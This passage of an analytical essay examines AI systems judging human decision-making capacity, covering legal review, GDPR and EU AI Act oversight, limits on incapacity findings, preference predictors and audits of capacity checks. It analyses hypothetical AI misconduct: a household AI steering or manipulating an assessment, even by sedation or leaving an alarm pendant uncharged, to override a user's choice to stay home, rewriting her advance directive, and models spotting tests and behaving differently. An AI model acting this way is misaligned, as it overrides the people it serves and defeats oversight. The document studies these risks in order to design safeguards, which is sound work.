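The committee also found that services used the presumption of capacity as an excuse for neglect, claiming that people had capacity to agree to poor care or no care. Bartlett notes that they did this particularly when the choice saved the provider money. An AI company could do the same by presuming that a confused customer has capacity to buy an expensive subscription. Referring people who agree as well as people who refuse would reduce this risk.

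### Challenging a finding in the Court of Protection

The Court of Protection can overturn a finding of incapacity, but the person concerned rarely gets a case there without help. *Welfare cases in the Court of Protection* (Series, Fennell and colleagues, 2017) examined 251 case files from 2014–15 and surveyed public bodies about their cases. It found that people alleged to lack capacity almost never started an ordinary welfare case, and that the court rarely ended one by declaring that the person had capacity. Public authorities mainly used these cases to get approval for what they already wanted to do.

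People detained in care homes or hospitals used a different procedure and did much better. They started a large share of the reviews of detention themselves, and in 40% of their applications they asked the court to declare that they had capacity. Many reviews ended the detention. Series and colleagues think the likely reason for the difference is that detained people are entitled to notice of their right to challenge, an advocate, specialist representation and legal aid. Even so, most detained people never went to court.

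Ruth would need the same help from someone outside the house. Her AI manages her appointments and could handle her letters, so it might be the first to read a notice telling her how to appeal against its finding. The notice should reach her on paper and through someone she has named. It should give the AI's reasons, quote her own answers and include the telephone number of an advocate. The AI's company shouldn't choose that advocate. The Lords committee heard that public bodies commissioned the advocates who were supposed to challenge them, and that this sometimes compromised the advocates' work.

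The committee wanted cases to reach court when the person objects, even if everyone caring for her agrees. But court is slow and expensive. Ordinary welfare cases took a median of four months according to the court's files, and nine according to local authorities. The corresponding medians for detention reviews were five and seven months. A significant proportion of the people in the sample died before their reviews finished. Series and colleagues estimated that a typical welfare case cost a local authority about £13,000 and a detention review about £10,000. These figures are over a decade old, and they leave out what the other parties spent.

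Suppose an AI company has a million users and 1% of them need an assessment each year. Sending all 10,000 cases to court at £13,000 each would cost £130 million. It would also increase the court's workload by about a quarter, since the Ministry of Justice's *Family Court Statistics Quarterly* records 10,554 applications under the 2005 act in the last three months of 2025. If an independent assessment takes half a day, 25 people working 200 days a year could do all 10,000. Independent assessors should therefore see everyone who needs an assessment, and a court or tribunal should hear appeals.

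Appeals needn't take months. In Ontario, a patient can challenge a finding of incapacity before the Consent and Capacity Board, which must start the hearing within seven days of the application and decide within a day of the hearing's end. Except in an emergency, doctors must generally wait for the board's decision before treating the patient. The Lords committee rejected a tribunal for England because it feared losing the court's expertise and increasing costs. But Ontario's pause is essential for an AI's findings, because an appeal would help Ruth much less once the AI has given up her house.

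### When independent assessment becomes a queue

England already has independent assessment on a large scale. Under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, a care home or hospital that confines someone who lacks capacity to consent must apply to the local authority, which arranges independent assessments. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, England, 2024 to 2025* reports 364,900 applications in a year. Local authorities completed only 21.1% of standard, non-urgent applications within the 21-day legal limit. Completed applications of all types took an average of 126 days, and local authorities closed half of them without an assessment.

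Only 2.5% of fully assessed applications were refused, some because the person had died or her circumstances had changed. The approval rate alone can't show whether care homes apply only in clear cases or assessors defer to them.

The emergency procedure is a warning to designers. The Care Quality Commission's *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2023/24* reports that a provider can grant itself an urgent authorisation for up to seven days, with a possible extension of seven more. In 2024–25, providers used this emergency power in 58% of applications, and even an extended authorisation could expire long before an assessor arrived. An AI with a similar power would have reason to call everything urgent. Any emergency authorisation it grants itself should expire within hours, and the AI should not be able to renew it.

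In 2014 the Lords committee called the safeguards unfit for purpose. Its chairman, Lord Hardie, said in the UK Parliament's *The Mental Capacity Act is failing, says Lords* (2014) that tens of thousands of people seemed to be detained without the law's protection. Parliament passed a replacement, the Liberty Protection Safeguards, in 2019, but no government has brought it into force. The UK government's *Improved safeguarding and protections for vulnerable people* announced a consultation on it for 2026.

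### The 2026 ruling on detention

The Supreme Court's decision of June 2026, which took effect immediately, may leave fewer people with outside review. Since the *Cheshire West* case in 2014, courts had treated people without capacity as deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026) puts the number of people in that position in England and Wales at about 400,000. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) explains that courts must now weigh all the circumstances, including the purpose of the restrictions and whether the person accepts them.

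The Justice Gap's *Supreme Court ruling ‘sets us back decades and removes safeguards…for disabled people’* reports charities' fears that fewer people will get advocates, reviews and legal challenges. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* describes an early case that partly supports those fears. A 25-year-old man with severe learning disabilities lived under continuous supervision, and staff physically redirected him when necessary. The judge held that he was not deprived of his liberty, because the restrictions protected him and were fairly normal for someone with his needs. The judge declined to order a mandatory review hearing but welcomed an offer to fund an advocate for a year.

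People who object still have a stronger claim to protection. *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Open Justice Court of Protection, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Judge Hilder considered the case of a woman known as BW, who was objecting as loudly and often as her condition allowed. The judge called her situation "the very exemplar of why the state is under an obligation to provide safeguards".

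A designer should ensure that an AI's finding is reviewed even if the person seems content and doesn't complain. The AI can influence how content Ruth seems, with a sedative or just by never mentioning home.

### Guardianship in the United States

In American guardianship cases, a court hearing may achieve little when nobody argues against the petition. The evidence is old and patchy, because many states don't collect good data. In a national study published in 1994, the Center for Social Gerontology found that judges granted 94% of petitions for guardianship. Only about a third of the people concerned had a lawyer, and a quarter of hearings lasted less than five minutes. Many of those people may well have lacked capacity, but a five-minute hearing without a lawyer was unlikely to identify the people who had it.

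People under guardianship can also lose what they need to end it. When Britney Spears's conservatorship began in 2008, the court found that she lacked capacity to hire her own lawyer and appointed one for her. During the conservatorship, her money paid for lawyers on both sides. In June 2021 she told the court that she hadn't known she could petition to end it. A judge let her choose a lawyer that July, and the conservatorship ended in November.

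A finding that Ruth can't decide about housing should therefore never affect her power to contact or pay a lawyer, or to appeal. The AI should also have to prove its case again at fixed intervals, so that she doesn't have to prove she has recovered.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. If Ruth's AI found her incapable and signed away her home on that basis, Article 22 would almost certainly apply.

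The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on a contract or consent must still let Ruth obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, as a capacity finding usually would, the company needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. She might have given that consent when she set up the AI. She can withdraw it at any time, but an AI that has found she lacks capacity might treat her withdrawal as invalid.

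Human approval takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the human really decides. European regulators have advised that a token gesture isn't enough. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision when a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the AI's findings would probably still fall under the article if a reviewer nearly always approved them. Britain loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

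Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight more directly. Once it applies, providers will have to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. But the experiments with clinicians suggest that knowing about a machine's limits doesn't reliably stop people from deferring to it. When a system identifies people remotely by face or other biometric features, the article normally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for capacity judgments.

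Article 14 might not cover Ruth's AI. The act's list of high-risk uses includes helping judges establish facts and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, but not assessing capacity. Capacity software could still count as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside approval. A household AI that makes its own findings about housing probably falls outside both categories, so designers can't rely on Article 14 to require a second assessor.

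### Would a machine treat people more equally?

Human assessors often disagree about the same person, and the Care Quality Commission found wide variation in how local authorities managed applications to detain people. A machine could apply one standard to everyone, assess people without a waiting list, and keep a complete record. Engineers could also rerun an assessment with a different name or accent to see whether the result changed, which they can't do with a doctor.

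These are real advantages, but consistency also makes a mistake harder to correct. If one doctor wrongly finds Ruth incapable, a second doctor who makes that mistake 5% of the time, independently of the first, has a 95% chance of clearing her. If a machine makes the mistake and an identical copy hears the appeal, the copy will probably repeat it. The machine may also misjudge the same kinds of people every time, such as those who have trouble finding words after a stroke.

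A sufficiently accurate machine would still be fairer overall. If it made false findings only 0.1% of the time, it would wrong fewer people than two independent doctors who must agree, even if every appeal failed. Nobody has shown an error rate that low, and the emergency-department model's rate is 4.7%.

The argument from equal treatment also assumes a machine with no stake in the result, so it doesn't support letting Ruth's household AI judge her. If that AI favours moving people, being consistent will only make it favour moving them in every case. The argument does support giving a separate program a veto. The program could block an override if the assessor had left out an option, or if Ruth's answers would have passed in someone else's case, but it could never find her incapable itself. Its mistaken vetoes would leave some people who lack capacity unprotected. If the AI, the human assessor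 and the program each independently recognise 90% of people who lack capacity, only 73% of those people will be recognised by all three. Relatives or doctors who think someone has wrongly kept the final say would therefore need a way to appeal too.

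## Limiting what a finding of incapacity permits

An independent assessor will still make some false findings, and the AI may still influence the evidence she sees. Designers can reduce the damage by limiting what a finding permits. This also reduces the AI's incentive to seek a false one, because what it gains from a finding is

W(best action allowed with the finding) − W(best action allowed without it).

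In Ruth's case the AI still expects 75 points of welfare if she moves and 60 if she stays. Suppose steering an assessment towards incapacity would lower expected welfare by 2 points, mostly because it would annoy Ruth. Suppose also that she has named her niece to decide for her if she ever can't. The table compares four powers that a finding could give the AI, using invented probabilities.

| Power that depends on the finding | How the AI could gain from it | Expected gain | Gain after the cost of 2 |
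|---|---|---|---|
| Decide where Ruth lives | It moves her | 15 | 13 |
| Hold back for 72 hours her letter turning down the flat | A 10% chance that she changes her mind | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Offer her help at home | No gain, because it may offer help anyway | 0 | −2 |
| Ask her niece to decide | A 30% chance that the niece chooses the move | 4.5 | 2.5 |

An AI has a strong reason to wrongly find that Ruth lacks capacity if the finding gives it full authority to decide for her. The reason is weaker if the finding only lets the AI refer the decision to her niece. The delay from a referral isn't enough to justify steering the assessment, but it would be if steering had no downside. If the finding only lets the AI offer Ruth help, it has no reason to misjudge her.

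Designers can fix the referral with two rules. The AI may call the niece about the same warning signs whether or not it thinks Ruth lacks capacity, and the niece may decide only after an outside assessor has found incapacity. The AI's own finding then makes no difference to the referral. The delay is safe only if it can't be renewed. If one finding allowed ten delays in a row, each with a 10% chance of changing Ruth's mind, the expected gain would be 15 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or nearly 10 points.

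### Five limits and how they can fail

A finding of incapacity should cover one decision, such as whether to move into a particular flat now. An AI could get around this limit by defining the decision broadly, as "living arrangements", or by seeking separate findings about using the stairs, the cooker and the garden until the person could hardly live at home. Someone other than the AI should therefore define the decision before the assessment, and reviewers should look at related findings together.

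The finding also needs an expiry date. If an infection muddles Ruth for ten days and the finding lasts thirty, she spends twenty days able to decide but not allowed to. A missed reassessment should end the finding, because the AI would otherwise gain by missing it. But an expiry date achieves little if the AI has already signed a year's tenancy, so whatever it does under the finding should end when the finding does.

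Under the 2005 act, a decision-maker must consider whether a less restrictive step would achieve the purpose as effectively, so the result depends on which purpose is chosen. An alarm pendant may be enough to stop Ruth lying on the floor all night after a fall, but only the move will raise her welfare to 75. The designers should require the AI to name the specific harm it aims to prevent. They should also check why a milder step failed, because an AI that favoured the move could leave the pendant uncharged.

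Reversible steps should come before irreversible ones. Ruth could spend a fortnight in the supported housing while somebody looks after her house. But a long trial may not be reversible in practice, because after three months without stairs she might no longer be able to climb her own. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm if she has an untreated infection.

The last limit puts the person's own values before the AI's forecast. London and Heidari offer a precise version. Let Q be the lives open to Ruth beforehand, Q′ the lives open to her afterwards, v her own valuation of a life, and M(Q, v) the best of the lives in Q by that valuation. An interaction with her is permissible only if

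for every b in M(Q, v), there is some b′ in Q′ with v(b′) ⪰ v(b).

v scores a life on several dimensions, and ⪰ means "at least as good on every dimension". More safety therefore can't compensate Ruth for losing her kitchen, and the AI's totals of 75 and 60 are irrelevant. The weakness is that somebody has to supply v, which London and Heidari treat as fixed. They do not intend anyone to automate their model.

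They do allow some paternalism. In their example, a man absorbed in conversation boards a downtown train when he wants to go uptown, and his friend drags him off. This is permissible because the friend knows what the man would choose, knows he has missed a fact, has no time to tell him, and uses proportionate means. Injuring him would be disproportionate. Ruth's move doesn't meet the condition about time, because the AI has weeks to tell her anything she has missed.

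### When the AI supplies the person's values

Under a best-interests standard, an AI that determines the content of the decision will rely on its own welfare forecast, so a finding of incapacity leads to the move it already favoured. Under substituted judgment, it will predict what Ruth would have chosen. People can test such predictions while Ruth still has capacity by having the AI record its guesses about her decisions and comparing them with what she does. A welfare forecast is harder to test because the AI can influence how content she later seems.

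But substituted judgment can also be abused. Predicting what Ruth would choose easily turns into predicting what she would choose if she were fully informed. If the AI decides what counts as information, it will tend to predict that she would agree with it.

Researchers have proposed software called patient preference predictors to infer what an incapacitated patient wants. The original idea was to use the preferences of people of similar age, religion and background. A newer proposal would fine-tune a language model on material from the patient herself, such as her earlier medical decisions. The main argument for both is that relatives often guess wrong. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which they did so in about a third of cases.

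Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) reviewed the debate in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* They searched three databases, found 1,017 records and included 16 publications, half of them commentaries. They found fewer arguments in favour (better predictions, less strain on families and lower costs) than against, which included biased data, loss of privacy, unexplained results and harm to autonomy. They did not grade the quality of the publications, so the balance of arguments doesn't show which side is right. They knew of no working prototype for clinical use.

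Even if the predictions were excellent, the review's objection that people care about how others decide for them, as well as what they decide, would still hold. Ruth might prefer her niece's honest guess to a more accurate one from software. However, in an earlier survey of 1,169 people that the review describes, 78.9% said they would want a predictor used if a car accident left them incapacitated, and 15.2% said they would not.

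Doctors seem warier. Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024) surveyed 200 German anaesthesiologists and 200 internists for *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*. The doctors read a short description of a hospital program that would predict patients' preferences when there was no valid advance directive and their wishes were largely unknown. Asked about risks in their own words, 146 mentioned dehumanised decisions, 55 overreliance on the program and 46 wrong predictions. As for benefits, 122 expected faster decisions and 88 more objective ones. More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace the program's reasoning.

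The survey recruited doctors online, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most. None of them had used such a program. One doctor wrote that irrational decisions are "sometimes also legitimate". This is a serious problem for a predictor that assumes people choose sensibly, because it will be least accurate about people with unusual reasons.

Sim and colleagues built a prototype that shows how easily a predictor can seem more accurate than it is. Fifteen people aged 41 to 68 described their values to an AI agent and decided whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios. They saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons only after deciding. They agreed with the recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then said the recommendation matched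 what they wanted. The agent had predicted the original choice in only 56 cases, about 75%.

In those nine cases, people may have learned something from the agent's reasons, or the agent may merely have persuaded them. Either way, anyone testing a predictor should compare its predictions with choices people made before seeing them. If the household AI could discuss its predictions with Ruth first, it could improve its score by persuading her.

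### One system for both judgments

Letting the same system find Ruth incapable and predict what she "really" wants is especially dangerous. *Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* (Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could go wrong even with a clinician in charge. The clinician must decide whether the patient can currently express a preference. If an AI's inferred preference influences that judgment, an error can reinforce itself until everyone permanently rejects what the patient actually wants.

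The AI in Ruth's house might predict that she would want to move. When she refuses, it treats the mismatch as a sign that she is not herself and finds her incapable. It then acts on its prediction and may record the move as her preference, which makes it more confident in its next prediction.

Suppose a system correctly predicts the choices of 750 out of 1,000 capable people, and treats anyone who chooses differently from its prediction as incapable. It will wrongly find the other 250 incapable and replace their choices with its incorrect predictions. Only the people who chose what it predicted will keep control of their decisions.

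Designers should therefore keep the prediction from whoever assesses capacity, and release it only after a finding of incapacity. Even then, it should only be evidence for Ruth's niece to weigh when she decides. It would also be sensible to let a prediction that Ruth would refuse count against the move, but never to let a prediction that she would agree outweigh her current objection.

### Helping people decide

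Supported decision-making is meant to avoid substituting anyone else's judgment for the person's. The UN Committee wants it to replace capacity tests, and Gordon, Gardiner and colleagues (2022), in *From Substitute to Supported Decision Making*, likewise read the disability convention as requiring countries to abolish substitute decision-making. Designers who keep capacity tests also have a reason to want supported decision-making, because the AI can support Ruth without finding that she lacks capacity and so has no reason to seek that finding in order to help her.

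Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose that language models provide some of this support. They point out that patients often consent to surgery after one conversation with a doctor, though nobody buys a house after speaking to the estate agent only once. In their scheme, a doctor first discusses the patient's goals with her. She then talks to a consent application at home for as long as she likes, and can ask it questions she would be embarrassed to ask a busy surgeon. The application reports her questions and any gaps in her understanding to the doctor, who discusses them with her before confirming consent.

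The application would also help patients clarify vague values. If Ruth says independence matters to her, it might ask whether she means cooking for herself, going out alone or not having staff in her home. Allen and colleagues recognise that such questions can steer people, so they suggest checking whether patients' choices fit the values they stated earlier, stay stable when they reconsider, and come with reasons they can explain. A change in what people choose wouldn't prove steering, because good support should change some decisions. They think refusals might even rise, since it may be easier to say no to software than to a doctor.

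The same application would flag signs that a patient lacks understanding or capacity. Ruth could then damage her own case by using the help properly, for instance by asking the same question three times until she understood the answer. As with the log of a child's hesitations, a flag should lead to more help and not count as evidence of incapacity. The AI should be free to use the record in her favour, for example if it shows she eventually explained the risks correctly.

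There is moderate evidence that support from people improves some outcomes in mental health care. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, reviewed 140 articles about helping patients take part in planning their treatment. Eight of 13 studies of general psychiatric symptoms found significant improvements, some of them only in before-and-after comparisons. But none of the six controlled studies of depression found a significant advantage over usual care, and only one of seven controlled studies of quality of life did. According to *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?*, shared decision-making was only weakly associated with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials.

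Supported decision-making also isn't mainly meant to improve health. If Ruth understands her options and stays at home, the support has worked even if she falls in March. Designers therefore shouldn't train a supporting AI on her later health or welfare, because that would reward it for steering her.

### Decisions made in advance

People can also decide, while they have capacity, what should happen if they lose it. A psychiatric advance directive records the treatment and support someone wants in a future crisis. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of such directives in Lyon, Paris and Marseille. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and hospitals had admitted all of them against their will within the past year. Half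 could write a directive with a peer worker, someone with personal experience of mental illness who was trained to support others. The rest had usual care and could write one on their own.

Over the next year, 27.0% of the first group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the second. Total admissions did not differ significantly. In the first group, 107 of the 196 people completed a directive, 29 used it in a crisis, and 22 had it followed. The difference in compulsory admissions amounts to about 25 people, more than the 22 whose directives were followed, so the peer workers' support or the planning itself may explain part of the effect. Other trials had similar results. *Advance statements in mental healthcare* reports that crisis planning reduced compulsory admissions by 25% compared with usual care. However, *Advance Statements for Black African and Caribbean people (AdStAC)*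 describes uptake of these plans as low, even in the United States and Scotland, which have laws providing for them.

Ruth could write that if she loses capacity to decide about housing, her niece should try a daily carer before considering a move. A directive like this limits the AI in a way she has chosen, though it can't settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser about whether her earlier wishes should override her later ones. Somebody other than the AI should help her draft it, and the AI must not be able to edit it. Mouchabac and colleagues suggest that an AI should be able to judge whether a directive applies and modify it if "necessary". They would require a professional to validate what the AI does, but a household AI with that power could rewrite any directive that restricted it.

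Self-imposed restrictions work over shorter periods. Joanne, who asks for a gambling block on Sundays and cancels it on Friday nights, could choose a block that stays on for a set time after she cancels it. Suppose she values rewards by the formula A / (1 + D) used earlier, with gambling worth 40 immediately and keeping her money worth 100 three days later. If cancelling takes effect immediately, on Friday she values gambling at 40 and keeping her money at 25, so she cancels. If it takes two days, she values gambling at 40/3, about 13, and keeping her money at 100/6, about 17, so she has no reason to cancel.

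Because Joanne chose the delay, the AI can enforce it without finding her incapable. She can still end the block for good, but she has to wait two days. However, an AI could persuade people to accept much broader restrictions, such as letting it decide for them whenever they seem confused. A restriction chosen in advance should name the action it blocks and how long the block lasts, and the AI shouldn't recommend restrictions that expand its own powers.

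ChatGPT's Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out in May 2026, is a much milder measure of this kind. An adult user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If the system detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief alert that self-harm came up, with no transcript. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

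Trusted Contact makes no finding of incapacity and gives ChatGPT no authority over the user. However, it works only for people who have set it up, and others may not know it exists. In September, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had never mentioned it to the reporter, her editor, several other users or a colleague who opened a new account. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app, and acknowledged the feature only when pressed. OpenAI told NPR that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures.

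A psychologist interviewed by NPR said that people in her support groups wanted to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly. Another doubted that people who feel they are a burden would respond to a chatbot's suggestion in a crisis. Both comments favour offering such measures when someone first sets up an account. Ruth, for example, would name her niece on the day the household AI arrives.

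### People who need more than the limits allow

Tight limits on what an AI may do can leave people who do lack capacity without protection. For example, a man with advanced dementia might live alone, leave the gas on and refuse all help. If his AI may only offer help and call his daughter, and she doesn't answer, he could die even though the AI followed its rules.

How much this counts against the limits depends partly on how common incapacity is. Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 people, recognises 42% of those who lack capacity and wrongly finds 5% of those with capacity incapable, as the clinicians in Sessums and Zembrzuska's review did. In this example, a wrongful forced move counts as 50 points of harm and a wrongful 72-hour delay as 1, and under tight limits each person rightly found incapable suffers 20 points while waiting for somebody else to act.

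| Share who lack capacity | Total harm with full authority | Total harm with tight limits |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 2,400 | about 300 |
| 26% | 1,850 | about 2,200 |

The limits do far better where incapacity is rare and somewhat worse where it is common. But full authority gives the AI more reason to make false findings. If that doubled its error rate among capable people to 10%, the harm from full authority in the second group would rise to 3,700 points. Where incapacity is common, as in hospitals and nursing homes, staff are often close enough to act quickly. If that halved the harm of waiting, the limits would cause about 1,100 points of harm in the second group and would again be the better choice.

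Overriding people's decisions doesn't always protect them either. *Psychiatric advance directives facilitated by peer workers among people with mental illness* notes that compulsory psychiatric admission is a very negative experience with little evidence of effectiveness. This doesn't resolve the case of the man with the gas, whose danger is obvious and immediate.

The objection is therefore strongest for people who live alone and are likely to lack capacity. Designers can protect them better by letting the AI take more precautions that are harmless and don't depend on a finding of incapacity. An AI could turn off any unattended gas ring, whether or not the user has capacity, and let the user turn it back on. The man might relight it and forget it again, so the AI must be able to call someone besides his daughter.

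## Testing a capacity check before and after release

A regulator or developer can test a capacity check for the bias behind the loophole without knowing who really has capacity. An auditor can't just count the check's mistakes, because nobody can look up whether Ruth really had capacity on a given morning. But whether or not she can weigh up a change of home, the check's finding shouldn't depend on whether she agrees with the AI.

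### Changing one feature at a time

The auditor takes a transcript in which somebody explains a decision, makes a copy with one feature changed, and runs the check on each version in a separate session. If one version leads to more findings of incapacity across many pairs, the cause must be either the changed feature or chance. *Exploring Biases of Large Language Models in the Field of Mental Health* used the same method to study gender and sexual orientation in descriptions of people with eating disorders.

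Changing the person's choice between versions of a transcript can also change the quality of her reasoning. *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a MacCAT-T item that scores whether the final choice follows logically from the person's own explanation. If Ruth praises her kitchen at length and then agrees to move, a good assessor should wonder why. The auditor could use only transcripts whose reasons would support either choice, but it is neater to keep Ruth's words the same and change what the AI recommended. She then says "I'm staying" in both versions, but refuses the AI's advice in one and follows it in the other.

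| What the auditor changes | What stays the same | Sound result |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's recommendation | The person's words, her options and any forecast of harm | The same finding |
| The forecast of harm | Her words and the recommendation | The same finding, if the bar is fixed |
| What a finding would permit, such as a nurse's visit or a forced move | Everything she and the AI said | The same finding |
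| Her age (45 or 75) or her diagnosis | Her answers | The same judgment of her abilities |
| Her dialect | Her meaning, which other speakers of the dialect should confirm | The same finding |

The most direct test of the loophole is to change what a finding of incapacity would permit, because a welfare-maximising AI gains from the finding only if it lets the AI do something. English law requires an impairment of the mind or brain for a finding of incapacity, so adding a diagnosis can properly change the legal result for someone who can't weigh the information. For that reason, the diagnosis row is about the person's abilities rather than the legal result.

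These criteria assume that the threshold for capacity stays the same whatever the stakes. A check that uses a risk-related standard would fail some of these tests by design, because of the asymmetry between consenting and refusing that Pugh discusses in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk* (2024). Its developer should have to publish how much the threshold rises with predicted harm, so that an auditor can see whether findings change more than that rise would explain.

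A check that always answered "has capacity" would pass every matched test. The auditor therefore needs some cases in which the person plainly lacks capacity, including some in which she agrees with the AI, and others in which she plainly has it. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that chatbots recommend, used 19 case descriptions, including two controls. One control described uncomplicated grief three weeks after the death of a spouse. The audit presented the cases to the models as if they came from a clinician, a family caregiver or the patient. A capacity audit could do the same, since Ruth's check should not become stricter just because her niece is describing her.

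### How many cases

Suppose a check finds incapacity in 10% of people who agree with the AI, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 15% among people who refuse. The usual statistical convention allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and asks for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power). With separate groups, the number needed in each is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

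Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.15, which gives about 680 cases per group. A slightly more exact formula gives 685. The number grows quickly as the difference gets smaller, and detecting a rise from 10% to 11% takes nearly 15,000.

Matched pairs usually need fewer cases, because each person serves as her own comparison. If 7% of people fail only in the version where they refuse, and 2% fail only in the version where they agree, about 280 pairs are enough. The 2% matters because language models sometimes give different answers to the same case. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, whereas changes caused by bias go mostly in one direction. The auditor could measure how much of the variation is random by running some identical pairs.

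The cases also have to be realistic and different from one another. *The use of experimental vignette studies to identify drivers of variations*, a review of research with written cases, recommends basing the cases on real data, clinical expertise and existing guidelines, and allowing for clustering in the answers. If an auditor builds the 685 cases from about 34 stories, with 20 versions of each, and results for versions of the same story have a correlation of 0.2, the cases carry only as much information as 143 independent ones.

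Good cases are hard to collect. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), an experiment on how clinical language models respond to patients' stated preferences, began with 98,759 notes from health workers. Automated screening and extraction reduced these to 22 usable cases, of which the experiment used two in its first phase and one in its second. An auditor who needs hundreds will probably have to pay people to be interviewed about real decisions.

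Testing many features also produces false alarms. With five independent tests at the 5% level, a fair check has a 23% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). The auditor should name the main test in advance, and agreement with the AI is the natural feature to test.

### What a clean result leaves open

If the auditor tests 685 people in each group and the check finds incapacity in exactly 10% of both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is still about −3 to +3 percentage points. A true rise of 3 points would mean 30 extra findings of incapacity for every 1,000 people who refuse and are assessed.

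A null result is also little evidence of accuracy, because a check can be wrong equally often about people who agree and people who refuse. Matched tests also cover only what happens once the transcript exists. Ruth's AI could pass every one and still assess her at eleven at night, assess her ten times, or leave out the option of a daily carer. To catch this, the auditor has to run the whole system in a simulated home for months of simulated time, and compare its behaviour when a finding would permit an override with its behaviour when a finding would permit nothing.

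Even an AI's judgments of transcripts may be different in use than in testing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of people's conduct and opinions with the same models' replies to those people. The replies were more agreeable or more non-committal. A household AI might likewise judge Ruth differently in a test than in conversation with her, so auditors should test the check in the form people will encounter.

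The model may also recognise the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random record of each kind, the models would have ranked the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Among each company's models, the newest did best. The study doesn't show whether models notice tests without being asked, or whether they behave differently when they do. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

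When a model can recognise a test, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The model might treat both versions of Ruth alike in the test and favour the move only in her house. A failure is more informative, though Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave badly because it has inferred that its actions will have no real consequences. Auditors can use the same method on their own cases by asking the model to separate them from real conversations, then replacing the ones it identifies most easily.

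### What published tests have found

No published test appears to keep a person's reasoning fixed and change only whether she agrees with the model. The closest study of capacity is *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026). The researchers turned the records of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment into standard case descriptions. They had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between several forms of guardianship, a legal adviser and no guardianship, then compared the answers with the recommendations of a hospital board made up of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a specialist in forensic medicine.

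Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the board most often, in 86.3% of cases. That figure is less impressive given that the board recommended full guardianship for 65.8% of the people, so a program that always gave that answer would have agreed that often. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. When the researchers repeated all the cases about a month later, the models gave the same answer 94% to 97% of the time, which suggests how much random variation a matched test would have to allow for.

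When the models erred, they tended to restrict people's freedom more. Turkish law has a milder route for people who ask for a guardian because of old age, disability or illness. The board chose it for 27 people, but the models got only about 30% of these cases right and most often recommended full guardianship instead. Aydogan and colleagues treat this as a serious failure and suggest that the models may give too much weight to diagnoses. They also point out that the case descriptions given to the models did not say whether the person had asked for a guardian, which the law requires for the milder route.

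The study tested general guardianship rather than capacity for a particular decision. Diagnosis strongly predicted the board's recommendations, and the board recommended full guardianship for 102 of the 112 people with dementia. A model could therefore agree with the board by following something close to a status rule based on diagnosis. Accuracy did not differ significantly by age or sex, but the study compared different people instead of changing only the age in one person's case, and it was too small to rule out modest differences.

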